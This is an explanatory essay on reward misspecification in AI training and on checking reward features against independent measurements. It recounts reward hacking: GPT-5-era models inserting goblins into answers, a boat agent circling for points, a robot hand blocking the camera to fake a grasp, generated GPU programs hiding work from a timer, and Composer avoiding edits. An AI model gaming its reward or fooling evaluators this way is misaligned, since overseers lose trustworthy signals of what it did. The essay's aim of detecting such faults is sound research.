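OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault in the training of ChatGPT. OpenAI trained its models with a reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT offered, and the models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as common in a Nerdy response as in any other.

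No test score fell and no training metric jumped, and a single mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless. The first investigation began because users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few answers asked for the word to be included. Months later, OpenAI found the cause by comparing answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward tended to favour the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

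That percentage counts datasets, so it does not show how strong the preference was. Some of the preference may have been legitimate, because the instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language and a goblin metaphor is playful. But the habit also spread to answers without that personality, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI attributes this to reinforcement learning, which can spread a habit beyond the setting that rewarded it, and to later training on model-written answers that contained the habit. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against goblins to its coding agent, Codex.

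### High scores for the wrong behaviour

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI put the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect progress towards finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing, and circled there instead of finishing. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored 20% higher on average than human players.

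The agent looked better than a person on the benchmark, and the fault was obvious only to somebody watching the boat. Records of human games might not have exposed it either. Most people try to finish a racing game, so their scores and their progress would probably have risen together.

Watching can fail too, if the agent's reward depends on what the watcher sees. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without a programmed reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned a reward r̂ that would explain their choices, on the assumption that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

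P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂))

where each sum runs over the time steps of one clip. The agent then trained on r̂.

OpenAI's announcement *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot that had to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. A network could predict the raters' choices perfectly and still be wrong about grasping, because the raters were wrong. More raters would not have helped if they all watched through the same camera. The researchers dealt with this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge.

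In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster programs for graphics processors. The reward was the speedup, the running time of a reference program divided by that of the new one. The timer, from the public benchmark KernelBench, timed only the processor's main stream, or queue of work. The language model learned to write programs that moved work to other streams, where the timer did not count it. Of 250 programs, 82 did this. The overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold, although the computation itself was no faster.

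In the paper's measurement procedure, each test runs for 30 minutes on a dedicated processor, with the two programs in random order. The procedure divides the results into seven groups, discards the test if the groups differ too much, and otherwise takes the median. Unusually large speedups must reappear on a second processor. These steps reduce noise and make the results more reliable, but they would not reveal the missing work, because a timer that omits a stream omits it on every run and every processor of that type.

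Li and colleagues warn that detecting exploits like this often takes careful human inspection. GitHub users found another, in which a program returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when its answer was later checked. After the researchers dealt with the loopholes they knew of, the average speedup was 3.12 and the median was 1.42.

### Faster traffic and longer journeys

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tests when agents exploit deliberately faulty rewards. In one simulation, a policy controls a few of the cars where a ramp joins a motorway. The goal is short journeys, but the reward uses the mean speed of all the cars. When the policy is a small neural network, its cars merge onto the motorway and slow the others slightly. Larger networks stop their cars on the ramp. The more numerous cars on the motorway can then drive faster, which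 raises the mean speed, but the cars on the ramp are stuck, so the mean journey time rises too.

An example with invented numbers shows how mean speed can rise while the mean journey takes longer. Twenty cars each have 10 kilometres to go, and one of them is on the ramp. If it merges, it drives at 20 metres per second and the others at 24, so the mean speed is 23.8 and the mean journey takes 421 seconds. If it stops, the others drive at 30 and the mean speed rises to 28.5. The others finish in 333 seconds, but if the stopped car takes an hour, the mean over all twenty is 497 seconds. The mean journey time rises without limit the longer that car waits, but its effect on the mean speed is limited because its speed can't fall below zero.

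Pan and colleagues sort such faults into three types:

- In *misweighting*, the reward contains the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance, as when it penalises acceleration too little.
- In *ontological misspecification*, it uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, as when mean speed replaces journey time.
- In *scope misspecification*, it measures the right quantity over too small an area or period, as when a city monitors speeds only on motorways and pushes congestion into local streets.

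Misweighting is an error in the weights, while the other two types are errors in the features. A program that measures distance from glass but not ceramics has a scope error.

The experiments covered nine faulty rewards in four simulations: traffic, the response to Covid, insulin for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. In five of the nine, larger networks did worse on the true reward. Those five were one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four ontological errors, and the single scope error. This is only a hint that wrong features do more harm than wrong weights, because the researchers made up all nine rewards.

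In four of the five, performance dropped suddenly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. A designer who tested mean speed with a small network would have seen the car merge sensibly, with no warning that a larger network would stop it. Longer training could have a similar effect. In one version of Riverraid, the faulty and true rewards rose together at first, but the true reward fell as training continued.

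The researchers knew the true reward throughout, so they could see these faults even though the agents' training signal did not reflect them. But they were surprised when some agents, rewarded for keeping a Riverraid plane alive while shooting as little as possible, exploited a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. They measured how often a detector rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. Each of the three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

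### Which checks would have caught these faults?

| Name | What the number depended on | A check that would have exposed the fault | Would ordinary behaviour have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping a brick | Height of the brick's underside | Lay a brick upside down on the table and read the score | Only if it included overturned bricks |
| Quality of a Connect Four move | A language model's rating | Try every reply under the rules of the game | Yes |
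| Nerdy personality | Style, and also creature words | Replace "goblin" with another word and score the answer again | Probably |
| Progress in a boat race | Targets hit | Record the boat's position on the course | Probably not |
| Grasping, as judged by people | Appearance from one camera | Add a second camera, or read contact forces from the simulator | Probably not |
| Speed of a program | Time on the main stream | Time a program with a known amount of work on another stream | Not if it all ran on the main stream |
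| Short journeys | Mean speed | Calculate journey times from the same trajectories | Probably |

Most of these checks take little effort, but they are easier to think of once the problem is known. A designer would have no obvious reason to check whether a personality reward favors mentions of goblins. The designer could instead search for any words that go with higher scores on the same task, which doesn't require guessing the right word in advance.

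The last column distinguishes initial faults from mismatches caused by optimisation. The Connect Four scores had an initial fault that any large sample of moves would reveal. The timer may have been accurate for every program that people had tried, but it became badly wrong when training favoured programs that used other streams. The brick case falls between these, because its feature was wrong from the first line of code but the error mattered little until the arm learned to turn bricks over. In every case the mismatch was possible before training, but testing can reveal it only if the behaviour available for testing includes it.

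Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the faulty and true rewards over 30 trajectories, both early in training and later. For mean speed at the junction, the correlation was negative, so comparing speed with journey time would have given a clear warning. In most of the other tasks it was strongly positive, even where agents went on to do badly by the true reward. It was also lower for trained agents than for agents early in training. A negative correlation is therefore a good reason to reject a feature, but a high correlation before training is weak evidence that the feature is safe to optimise.

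A learned reward can also come to measure something other than what its name says when its training data go out of date. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, before the agent performed well. A program that knew the true reward made these comparisons in place of people. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies. The researchers concluded that people should keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

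Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, from users' reactions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that part of the reward came from the edits the model made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and the rate of editing fell. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. The edit rate was a useful check because it could fall while the reward still looked good.

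Written criteria can fail in the same way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that beats the original model under the rubric but loses to it when judges compare their answers without a rubric.

### How common are such failures?

These cases show that even in competent work a feature can measure something other than what its name describes, but they don't show how often this happens. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples by 2020, from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. Such a collection doesn't count the features that worked. It is also more likely to include failures that are easy to see and fun to retell, such as a boat on fire, than subtle ones, such as a slightly miscalibrated score.

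These cases don't include faults that nobody noticed, and minor faults may never be published. The flipped brick, for example, got half a sentence in a paper about a successful method. For commercial training, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish, and OpenAI and Cursor both described problems they had already investigated and addressed.

The percentages in these cases do not show how common such failures are. About a fifth of the Connect Four scores were wrong, but they all came from one language model judging one game. About a third of the GPU programs exploited the timer, but they came from one training project and shared one fault. Pan and colleagues' figure of five out of nine comes from rewards they had designed to be wrong. To estimate how common the failures are, researchers would have to choose a sample of features before knowing whether they worked, and then test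 every one.

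## Do independent measurements of the same feature agree?

Calculating journey times alongside mean speed would have shown that the traffic reward was faulty, and a program that tried every reply exposed the bad Connect Four scores. Both checks measure a property in a second way and compare the results. Agreement between such measurements is called convergent validity. It is good evidence only if the second method is not prone to the same errors as the first, so choosing that method is much of the work.

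### Choosing a second method

A second method usually shares some assumptions with the program it checks. These are four options for "distance from fragile objects":

| Second method | Errors it can expose | Errors it may share |
|---|---|---|
| Motion capture, with markers on the objects | Poor object detection by the robot's cameras | Ignoring the plate, if nobody puts a marker on it |
| People rating short clips | Ignored objects, wrong signs, wrong units | Misjudged depth, if they watch through the robot's camera |
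| Code that another programmer writes from the same phrase | Slips in units, signs and geometry | Missing objects, if both programs read the same list |
| A judge from another model family | One model's odd reading of the phrase | Habits that language models have in common |

The choice of second measurement depends on the suspected fault. A second program that reads the same list of objects can't detect errors in that list, so a designer who doubts the list should ask people instead. Motion capture is better for checking distances. The more trusted of the two methods is the *reference measurement*. It can be slow and expensive because it only has to score a sample. It should stay out of the reward, or training will increase its score as well.

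A second method is also more independent if it doesn't start from the expected answer. Memmel, Yin and colleagues found in *D&A* (2026) that vision-language models, which take video as well as text, tend to assume that a robot has done what its instruction says. They asked GPT-5.3 to reward a robot for "unfolding the shirt" in a video where the robot was folding it. The model wrote code that measured how much the picture changed between frames, so any movement earned reward.

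The remedy uses two model calls. One describes the video without seeing the instruction, and the other compares that description with the instruction. A preliminary step lists the objects in the scene, so that the description covers the relevant ones without revealing which ones are relevant. With GPT-6 Astra as the model, this approach beat all seven methods in the comparison, including some that other researchers had trained on robot data.

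Once the designer has a second method, the check has four steps:

1. Sample states that vary in whatever might affect the score, such as the kind and size of object, the direction of approach and the distance.
2. Score every state with both methods, hiding each set of scores from whoever produces the other.
3. Compare both the order of the scores and their values.
4. Examine the largest disagreements one at a time and work out which method was wrong.

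The last step can also uncover faults in the reference, as it did in the Connect Four study.

### Why can scores correlate and still disagree?

*Spearman's rank correlation* compares the order of two sets of scores. Rank the n states from lowest to highest under each method, and let dᵢ be the difference between the two ranks of state i. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 if both methods put the states in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The formula uses only ranks, so doubling every distance from one method doesn't change ρ.

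Suppose a program measures from the gripper to the centre of each object instead of its surface (the numbers here are invented). When the gripper is 5 centimetres from the surface of a wineglass of radius 4 centimetres, the program returns 5 + 4 = 9. When the gripper is 5 centimetres beyond the end of a glass tray 60 centimetres long, it returns 5 + 30 = 35. The clearance is the same, but the program reports the tray as almost four times as far away. Under FLEX's sample formula, which penalises anything closer than 40 centimetres, the wineglass would add 0.31 to the penalty and the tray only 0.05.

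If the designer tests the program only on wineglasses of this size, every reading is the true clearance plus 4 centimetres, so the readings correlate perfectly with the true clearances. The correlation is still nearly perfect with glasses of slightly different sizes. The designer could mistake the average error of 4 centimetres for a constant offset, but subtracting it would give a reading of 31 centimetres for the tray instead of 5.

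Adding trays to the sample changes the result:

| Object | Clearance (cm) | Distance to centre (cm) | Rank by clearance | Rank by centre | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tray | 5 | 35 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Wineglass | 10 | 14 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tray | 12 | 42 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Wineglass | 20 | 24 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Tray | 25 | 55 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Here ρ = 1 − (6 × 10)/(6 × 35) ≈ 0.71. A designer might accept that figure, even though the program rates a gripper 5 centimetres from the tray as safer than one 20 centimetres from the wineglass. The fault is much easier to see in the individual errors, which are 30 centimetres for all three trays and 4 centimetres for all three wineglasses.

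### Allowing for agreement by chance

Some features sort states into categories, such as "too close" and "clear". The share of matching answers can then be misleading, because two methods will often match by luck if one category is very common. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the methods agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each method uses each category. Suppose that, by tape measure, the ball is too close in 10 of 100 positions. A program that always answers "clear" agrees with the tape measure on 90 positions, but pₑ is also 0.90, so κ = 0. Another program flags 5 of the 10 close positions and 5 others. It also agrees on 90, but its pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = 0.08/0.18 ≈ 0.44. When the categories have an order, as on a five-point scale, a weighted kappa counts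 large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 language models on three benchmarks. One of them, MT-Bench, consists of pairs of answers for which people had picked the better one or declared a tie. Exact match is the share of a model's verdicts that matched people's, and kappa adjusts that share for agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, every model's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points below its exact match. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.51, with an exact match of 84.9%.

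Chance agreement explains only part of this gap. If the three verdicts were equally common, pₑ would be about a third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because exact match leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. If so, the judges often preferred one of two answers that people considered equally good, and in training that preference would become a difference in reward.

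The judges' repeatability was weak evidence that they were right. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but reversing the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of pairs on the harder JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also very repeatable and strongly biased towards one position. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly as repeatable but had almost no such bias. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' reasoning, and some of the judges may do better without those restrictions.

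A judge's agreement with people also depended on what it was judging. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. A designer therefore has to measure a judge's agreement on the kind of states the feature will score.

### Comparing learned features with hand-written ones

Roboticists made comparisons of this kind before language models wrote their features. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced FERL, a method that lets a person teach a robot arm a feature by moving the arm. To teach distance from a laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable. The feature's value should fall steadily along this path, called a *feature trace*. A neural network learns the feature from pairs of states on the path, using the same kind of formula that Christiano and colleagues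 applied to pairs of clips.

The method uses an order because people are unreliable at putting exact numbers on what they want, as Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues explain in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022). An order is also quicker to give. In one experiment, a trace had 39 states on average, which gives 39 × 38/2 = 741 ordered pairs. An order doesn't determine the values, so the training also pushes all traces towards the same high value at the start and the same low value at the end.

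The researchers wrote code for six features and compared these hand-written versions with the learned ones at 10,000 arm positions drawn from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from the traces. They compared values, which is a stricter test than comparing order. In one condition they also moved the laptop to a place where nobody had taught the feature. The learned features closely resembled the hand-written ones in most cases. The clearest exception was a complex feature that penalised hitting two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them.

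The test treated the hand-written code as the truth. That code measured horizontal distance to a single laptop position, which is also what the person teaching the network was trying to convey. If the distance should have been to the laptop's edge, both versions would have been wrong in the same way. Twelve users also taught features in a simulator, and their errors were not significantly larger than an expert's, but with so few users a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The researchers had described the features to them, so the study shows that people can pass on a definition they are given, but not that they would have chosen the same one.

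### How well do judges agree with people about robots?

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboRewardBench, now the standard benchmark for models that judge robot behaviour. It has 2,831 videos from 14 types of robot, each with an instruction and a human-checked score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The benchmark reports a model's mean absolute error, (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|, where r̂ᵢ is the score the model predicts for video i and rᵢ is the human-checked score.

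In January 2026, the best model was RoboReward 8B, which the researchers had trained for the purpose. Its average error was 0.665 levels, compared with 0.811 for GPT-5. By October, *FLORA* (Leng, Man et al., 2026) reported average errors of 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.400 for the paper's own model, Flora-Rewarder.

Even when the average error is less than half a level, the error can vary widely between robots. In the January results, GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one set of videos and 1.366 on another, from a different robot. RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, had an error of 1.394 on videos from a two-armed robot.

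The benchmark may also be easier than real use. A language-model pipeline proposed many of the scores, people checked them, and Lee and colleagues discarded every example that failed the check. This makes the labels cleaner but probably removes ambiguous videos. The researchers also created many of the failures artificially, by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or cutting it short. GPT-5's error was 1.028 on the part of the benchmark that includes robots' own failures and 0.801 on the rest.

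A model can do much better on tests of order than on tests of values. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the rank correlation between the time steps of a video and a model's estimate of progress at each step. RoboReward 8B scored 0.877, yet its final scores missed the human ones by 1.11 levels. Lee and colleagues had found a smaller error for the same model, so the sample or the settings must matter too. The correlation only measures how consistently the estimates rise over time, so a model whose estimates rose at every step would get a perfect 1, even if the robot was steadily doing the wrong thing.

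GPT-6 Astra shows the same contrast. On successful runs, its progress estimates had a rank correlation with time of at least 0.989. Leng and colleagues had people label every half-second of 40 other runs as normal, suboptimal or a failure, and Astra identified none of the failures. Flora-Rewarder identified 53.3% of them but called about 11% of normal steps failures. Astra was almost as good as Flora-Rewarder at spotting bad actions in general, so it may have detected many of the failures but rated them as less serious. In one example, both models described a falling component, but only Flora-Rewarder, which was trained on human labels of this kind, called it a failure.

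### When methods share their errors

*TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that was supposed to put an onion into a big pot but left it on the table and put an egg on the pot instead. The correct score was 1, but four models gave 4, 5, 5 and 5. Their agreement alone would have suggested that the robot had more or less succeeded. But the models were closely related. Two were versions of Qwen3-VL, and the other two were RoboReward models, which Lee and colleagues had built by training Qwen3-VL further.

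Two methods agree more often when they make the same errors. Suppose two judges each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions and are both wrong on 4%. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on 100% and are both wrong on 20%. In the second case there are no disagreements to examine, so a designer should also check a random sample of the cases on which the methods agree.

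Judges of different designs don't necessarily make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All the models judged the same 5,003 pairs of a piece of work and a criterion. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For essays by language learners, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people.

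The researchers then looked at the 84 errors that one decision model, Jev, had made most confidently. Three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be about 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models repeated nearly as many of Jev's errors. The cause is unclear, but shared training data is one possibility. The Decider's training code uses labels from a model in the same family as one of the language models in the comparison.

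Some of these "errors" may be faults in the reference. The human raters had each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges read criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch wrote. If the raters followed conventions that those criteria left out, every judge would miss them in the same way. Raters also disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 confident errors that had several ratings. But the judges also repeated errors on some items on which the raters were unanimous, which disagreement among raters can't explain.

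People and models can share errors too. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) discusses an experiment in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored romantic attraction. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts such words weakly predicted attraction.

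On Campbell and Fiske's scale, agreement between two measurements is stronger evidence of validity when their methods are less alike. Two readers of the same transcript can easily be misled by the same words, whereas a tape measure and an object detector share few sources of error, so their agreement counts for much more. This scale is more useful than Pita's conclusion that agreement between a model and human coders shows reliability but not validity, which goes too far as a general rule.

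Pita's remedy is useful in either case. It breaks a construct into components, tests each one separately against quoted evidence, and combines the results by a stated rule. For the robot, the components could be which objects are present, which of them a light knock would break, and how far the ball's surface is from each, and the rule could be to take the smallest distance. A judge and a program might give the same overall result for the glass tray because both measured to its centre, and checking which point each one used would reveal this. A model can still take a shortcut on a single component, but the mistake is then easier to find.

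### Is the feature wrong, or do people disagree about the phrase?

Sometimes a feature can't match people's scores because people disagree with one another. One person may count a laptop as fragile and another may not. To check for this, the designer can ask several people to score the same states separately, then compare how closely their scores match one another with how closely they match the feature.

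| Do people agree with one another? | Does the feature agree with them? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No fault in these states, unless everyone shares an error |
| Yes | No | A faulty feature, or a convention missing from its definition |
| No | No | An unclear phrase, or raters who couldn't see well enough; the feature may be faulty too |
| No | Yes, with their average | A feature that matches an average few people hold |

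One of Pita's examples belongs in the second row. Several studies had used language models to find comments that appeal to authority, one of the values in a psychological theory of morality. On a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, the best human annotator scored 0.67 against the other annotators, and the best model scored 0.25. People could apply the idea fairly consistently, so the phrase was not the main problem. One model found authority 96% more often than people did, but 38% less often than they did after worked examples were added to its prompt.

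Rao and Callison-Burch's results for long answers to questions posted online show why the last row should be interpreted carefully. Individual raters matched the rounded average of the others only 55.4% of the time, while the judges matched the human labels 65% to 72% of the time. The judges' higher match rates don't show that they are better than people at this task, because a rule that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written each answer matched the labels 68.1% of the time, and no judge did significantly better.

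Averages can also hide how much people disagreed. For the learners' essays, 46.8% of the average ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels. One version of the Decider looked 0.46 levels too harsh when the researchers rounded those averages up, and almost unbiased when they rounded them down. Reporting unanimous and divided cases separately, as Rao and Callison-Burch did for some results, avoids making a conclusion depend on the rounding rule.

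To investigate why people's scores disagree, the designer can ask the same people to score the same clips again a few weeks later. If individuals change their answers, the task may be too hard to see or judge, and a second camera might help. If they repeat their answers but still disagree with each other, they probably understand the phrase differently. Asking about each part of the phrase separately can show which part they disagree on. For example, they might agree that the ball passed 10 centimetres from the laptop and disagree only about whether a laptop is fragile. More measurement can't settle that, so the designer has to decide whether laptops count as fragile and write the answer into the definition.

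## Can the feature be told apart from others that vary with it?

Suppose most of the objects on a table are wineglasses and plates. If a program measures distance from every object, fragile or not, its scores will match people's ratings of distance from fragile objects fairly well. A designer who checked only this might accept the program, although it ignores fragility. To catch the mistake, the designer also has to compare the scores with measurements of something else, such as distance from any object. If the scores match those measurements just as well, the feature lacks discriminant validity.

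A classic case in psychology is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. In 1936, the psychologist R. L. Thorndike compared its parts with those of a test of mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske later rearranged some of his results. Three subtests of social intelligence correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.29 to 0.48 with three subtests of mental alertness. These results gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

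### Comparing the correlations

Any score depends on both the property someone wants to measure and the method they use. Two scores can therefore correlate because the properties are related or because the methods are. To tell these explanations apart, Campbell and Fiske measured at least two properties by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

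The matrix below uses invented numbers for 100 scenes. Two properties, distance from fragile objects and distance from any object, are each measured by code and by human ratings. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, and those in bold are correlations between the two methods of measuring the same property.

| | Fragile, code | Any, code | Fragile, people | Any, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
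| Fragile, code | (1.00) | | | |
| Any, code | 0.90 | (1.00) | | |
| Fragile, people | **0.55** | 0.50 | (0.80) | |
| Any, people | 0.60 | **0.65** | 0.45 | (0.90) |

Campbell and Fiske compare the entries by four rules:

1. Different methods of measuring the same property should correlate well above zero.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlations between measurements that share neither the property nor the method.
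3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different properties measured by the same method.
4. The properties should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are compared.

The fragile-objects code correlates 0.55 with people's ratings of the same property. That is higher than the correlations of 0.31 to 0.46 between self-ratings and teammates' ratings for some of the best personality traits that Campbell and Fiske examined. But the code breaks the second rule, because it correlates 0.60 with people's ratings of distance from *any* object, and the third, because it correlates 0.90 with the code for that other feature. People's ratings of the two properties correlate only 0.45, so people distinguish them far better than the code does.

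The any-object code doesn't take fragility into account, yet it correlates 0.50 with people's ratings of distance from fragile objects. The program that tries to pick out the fragile objects correlates 0.55 in the same row, only 0.05 more. Perhaps the object detector labels nearly everything as fragile.

The any-object code passes the second rule, since 0.65 is higher than both 0.60 and 0.50, but it fails the third because 0.65 is lower than the same 0.90. Campbell and Fiske thought that failures of the third rule were probably typical in psychology, so a failure doesn't show which feature is at fault. Here the other comparisons suggest that it is the fragile-objects code. The fourth rule needs at least three properties, so the designer would have to add another, such as the ball's speed.

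The rules have weaknesses. As Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out, the original method mixes measurement error into the correlations and has no formal significance tests. Error matters because an unreliable measurement correlates less with everything. The usual correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

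- Fragile-objects code with people's fragile-objects ratings: 0.55 / √(1.00 × 0.80) ≈ 0.61
- Fragile-objects code with people's any-object ratings: 0.60 / √(1.00 × 0.90) ≈ 0.63

The code still narrowly fails the second rule. It would pass if the reliability of the fragile-objects ratings were 0.70 instead of 0.80, because the first figure would then be 0.66. With 100 scenes, each uncorrected correlation also has a standard error of about 0.07, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. The 0.90 is much stronger evidence because its standard error is about 0.02 and it doesn't depend on how consistently people rate.

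Marsh and colleagues recommend measuring each combination of property and method with several indicators, estimating the correlations with measurement error removed, and testing each rule statistically. For a reward feature, most of the measurement error usually comes from the human ratings, so having several people rate each scene is a good start.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar matrix for evaluating language models. Its traits include instability, and its methods include paraphrasing and translating a prompt. If a model's answers change a lot under translation but little under paraphrase, the proposal attributes the change to translation rather than general instability. It treats the underlying traits as unrelated, which a designer would need to confirm by measuring their correlations.

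### Why does this matter for a reward?

A psychologist who confuses two properties that always vary together may still make good predictions. But an agent can end up in scenes where they don't, and then it matters which one its reward measures.

Let Φ₁ be distance from fragile objects and Φ₂ distance from any object, both measured correctly. Suppose that they are equal for every path the robot could take in the scenes where people demonstrate the task. Then

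θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ = (θ₁ + θ₂)Φ₁

and the demonstrations can determine only the sum of the weights. Weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) explain them equally well, and more demonstrations in the same scenes won't help. In a new scene, a path might pass 40 centimetres from a wineglass and 5 from a napkin, so Φ₁ = 40 and Φ₂ = 5. With weights of (1, 0), the robot would consider this path safe. With weights of (0, 1), it would swerve away from the napkin, perhaps towards the glass.

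Test scenes can help tell two features apart if their correlation is below 1, but sometimes only a little. At a correlation of 0.90, the two features share 0.90² = 81% of their variation in the test scenes. Scenes like the one with the napkin contribute to the other 19%, and they may be much more common in a new kitchen.

### Avoiding a person or avoiding a laptop?

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of confusion with a real robot arm. The researchers asked twelve people to guide the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, and to keep the cup away from their bodies so that it would not spill on their clothes. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but none for distance from a person.

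The researchers had designed the learning algorithm to detect missing features. Its formula, exp(−βθᵀΦ(x)), is the same kind as FLEX's, but it treats θᵀΦ as a cost and adds a number β, which the algorithm estimates along with the weights. A high β means that some combination of the known features explains the path well. If β is low for every set of weights, that suggests the person cares about something the robot has no feature for.

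This worked for one starting position, where the algorithm found that none of its features explained the demonstrations. With another starting position, some participants' paths avoided their bodies but also stayed well away from the laptop. From one of these paths, the algorithm inferred with high confidence that the participant was protecting the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest route around their bodies, and for one such path the algorithm's confidence was low. With all twelve demonstrations, its confidence stayed fairly low, but avoiding the laptop was still the leading explanation.

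Bobu and colleagues call this a limitation of their method. The inference was reasonable, though, because someone protecting the laptop could have moved the arm the same way. The robot would also have behaved well as long as the person and the laptop stayed where they were. If someone moved the laptop, a robot that had learned to avoid it might carry hot coffee close to the person.

The same problem can arise when a person pushes the arm to correct it. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a person pushes the arm away from her body, the push also brings it closer to the table, and a standard algorithm learns to keep the arm low. The paper's solution is to ask whether an easier push would have had the same effect on the known features:

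β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

u is the actual push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Suppose a sideways push of strength 10 lowers the arm as much as a downward push of strength 2 (invented numbers). The difference in the denominator is 100 − 4 = 96, so β̂ is low and the robot largely ignores the push. If the person had pushed down with a strength of 2.2, the difference would have been 0.84 and β̂ would have been over 100 times higher.

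In the 2020 paper's user study, this method reduced errors when people corrected something the robot had no feature for, and made no significant difference when the robot had the right feature. But it relies on an easier way to change the known feature. If avoiding the person and avoiding the laptop require the same movement, there is no easier way, and the push looks like a correction about the laptop.

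### Asking for the missing demonstrations

A robot can also have the right feature but too little evidence about it. Someone who is concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass the laptop at all sorts of distances, even though they want the robot to avoid it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, introduced a method called ASQ that looks for such features and asks about them:

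1. It calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature that people consistently pay attention to should vary little.
2. It compares these variances with those of simulated demonstrators who either attend to the feature or ignore it, and works out which features people most likely neglected. A language model, GPT-5.2, has already removed features that seem irrelevant to the task.
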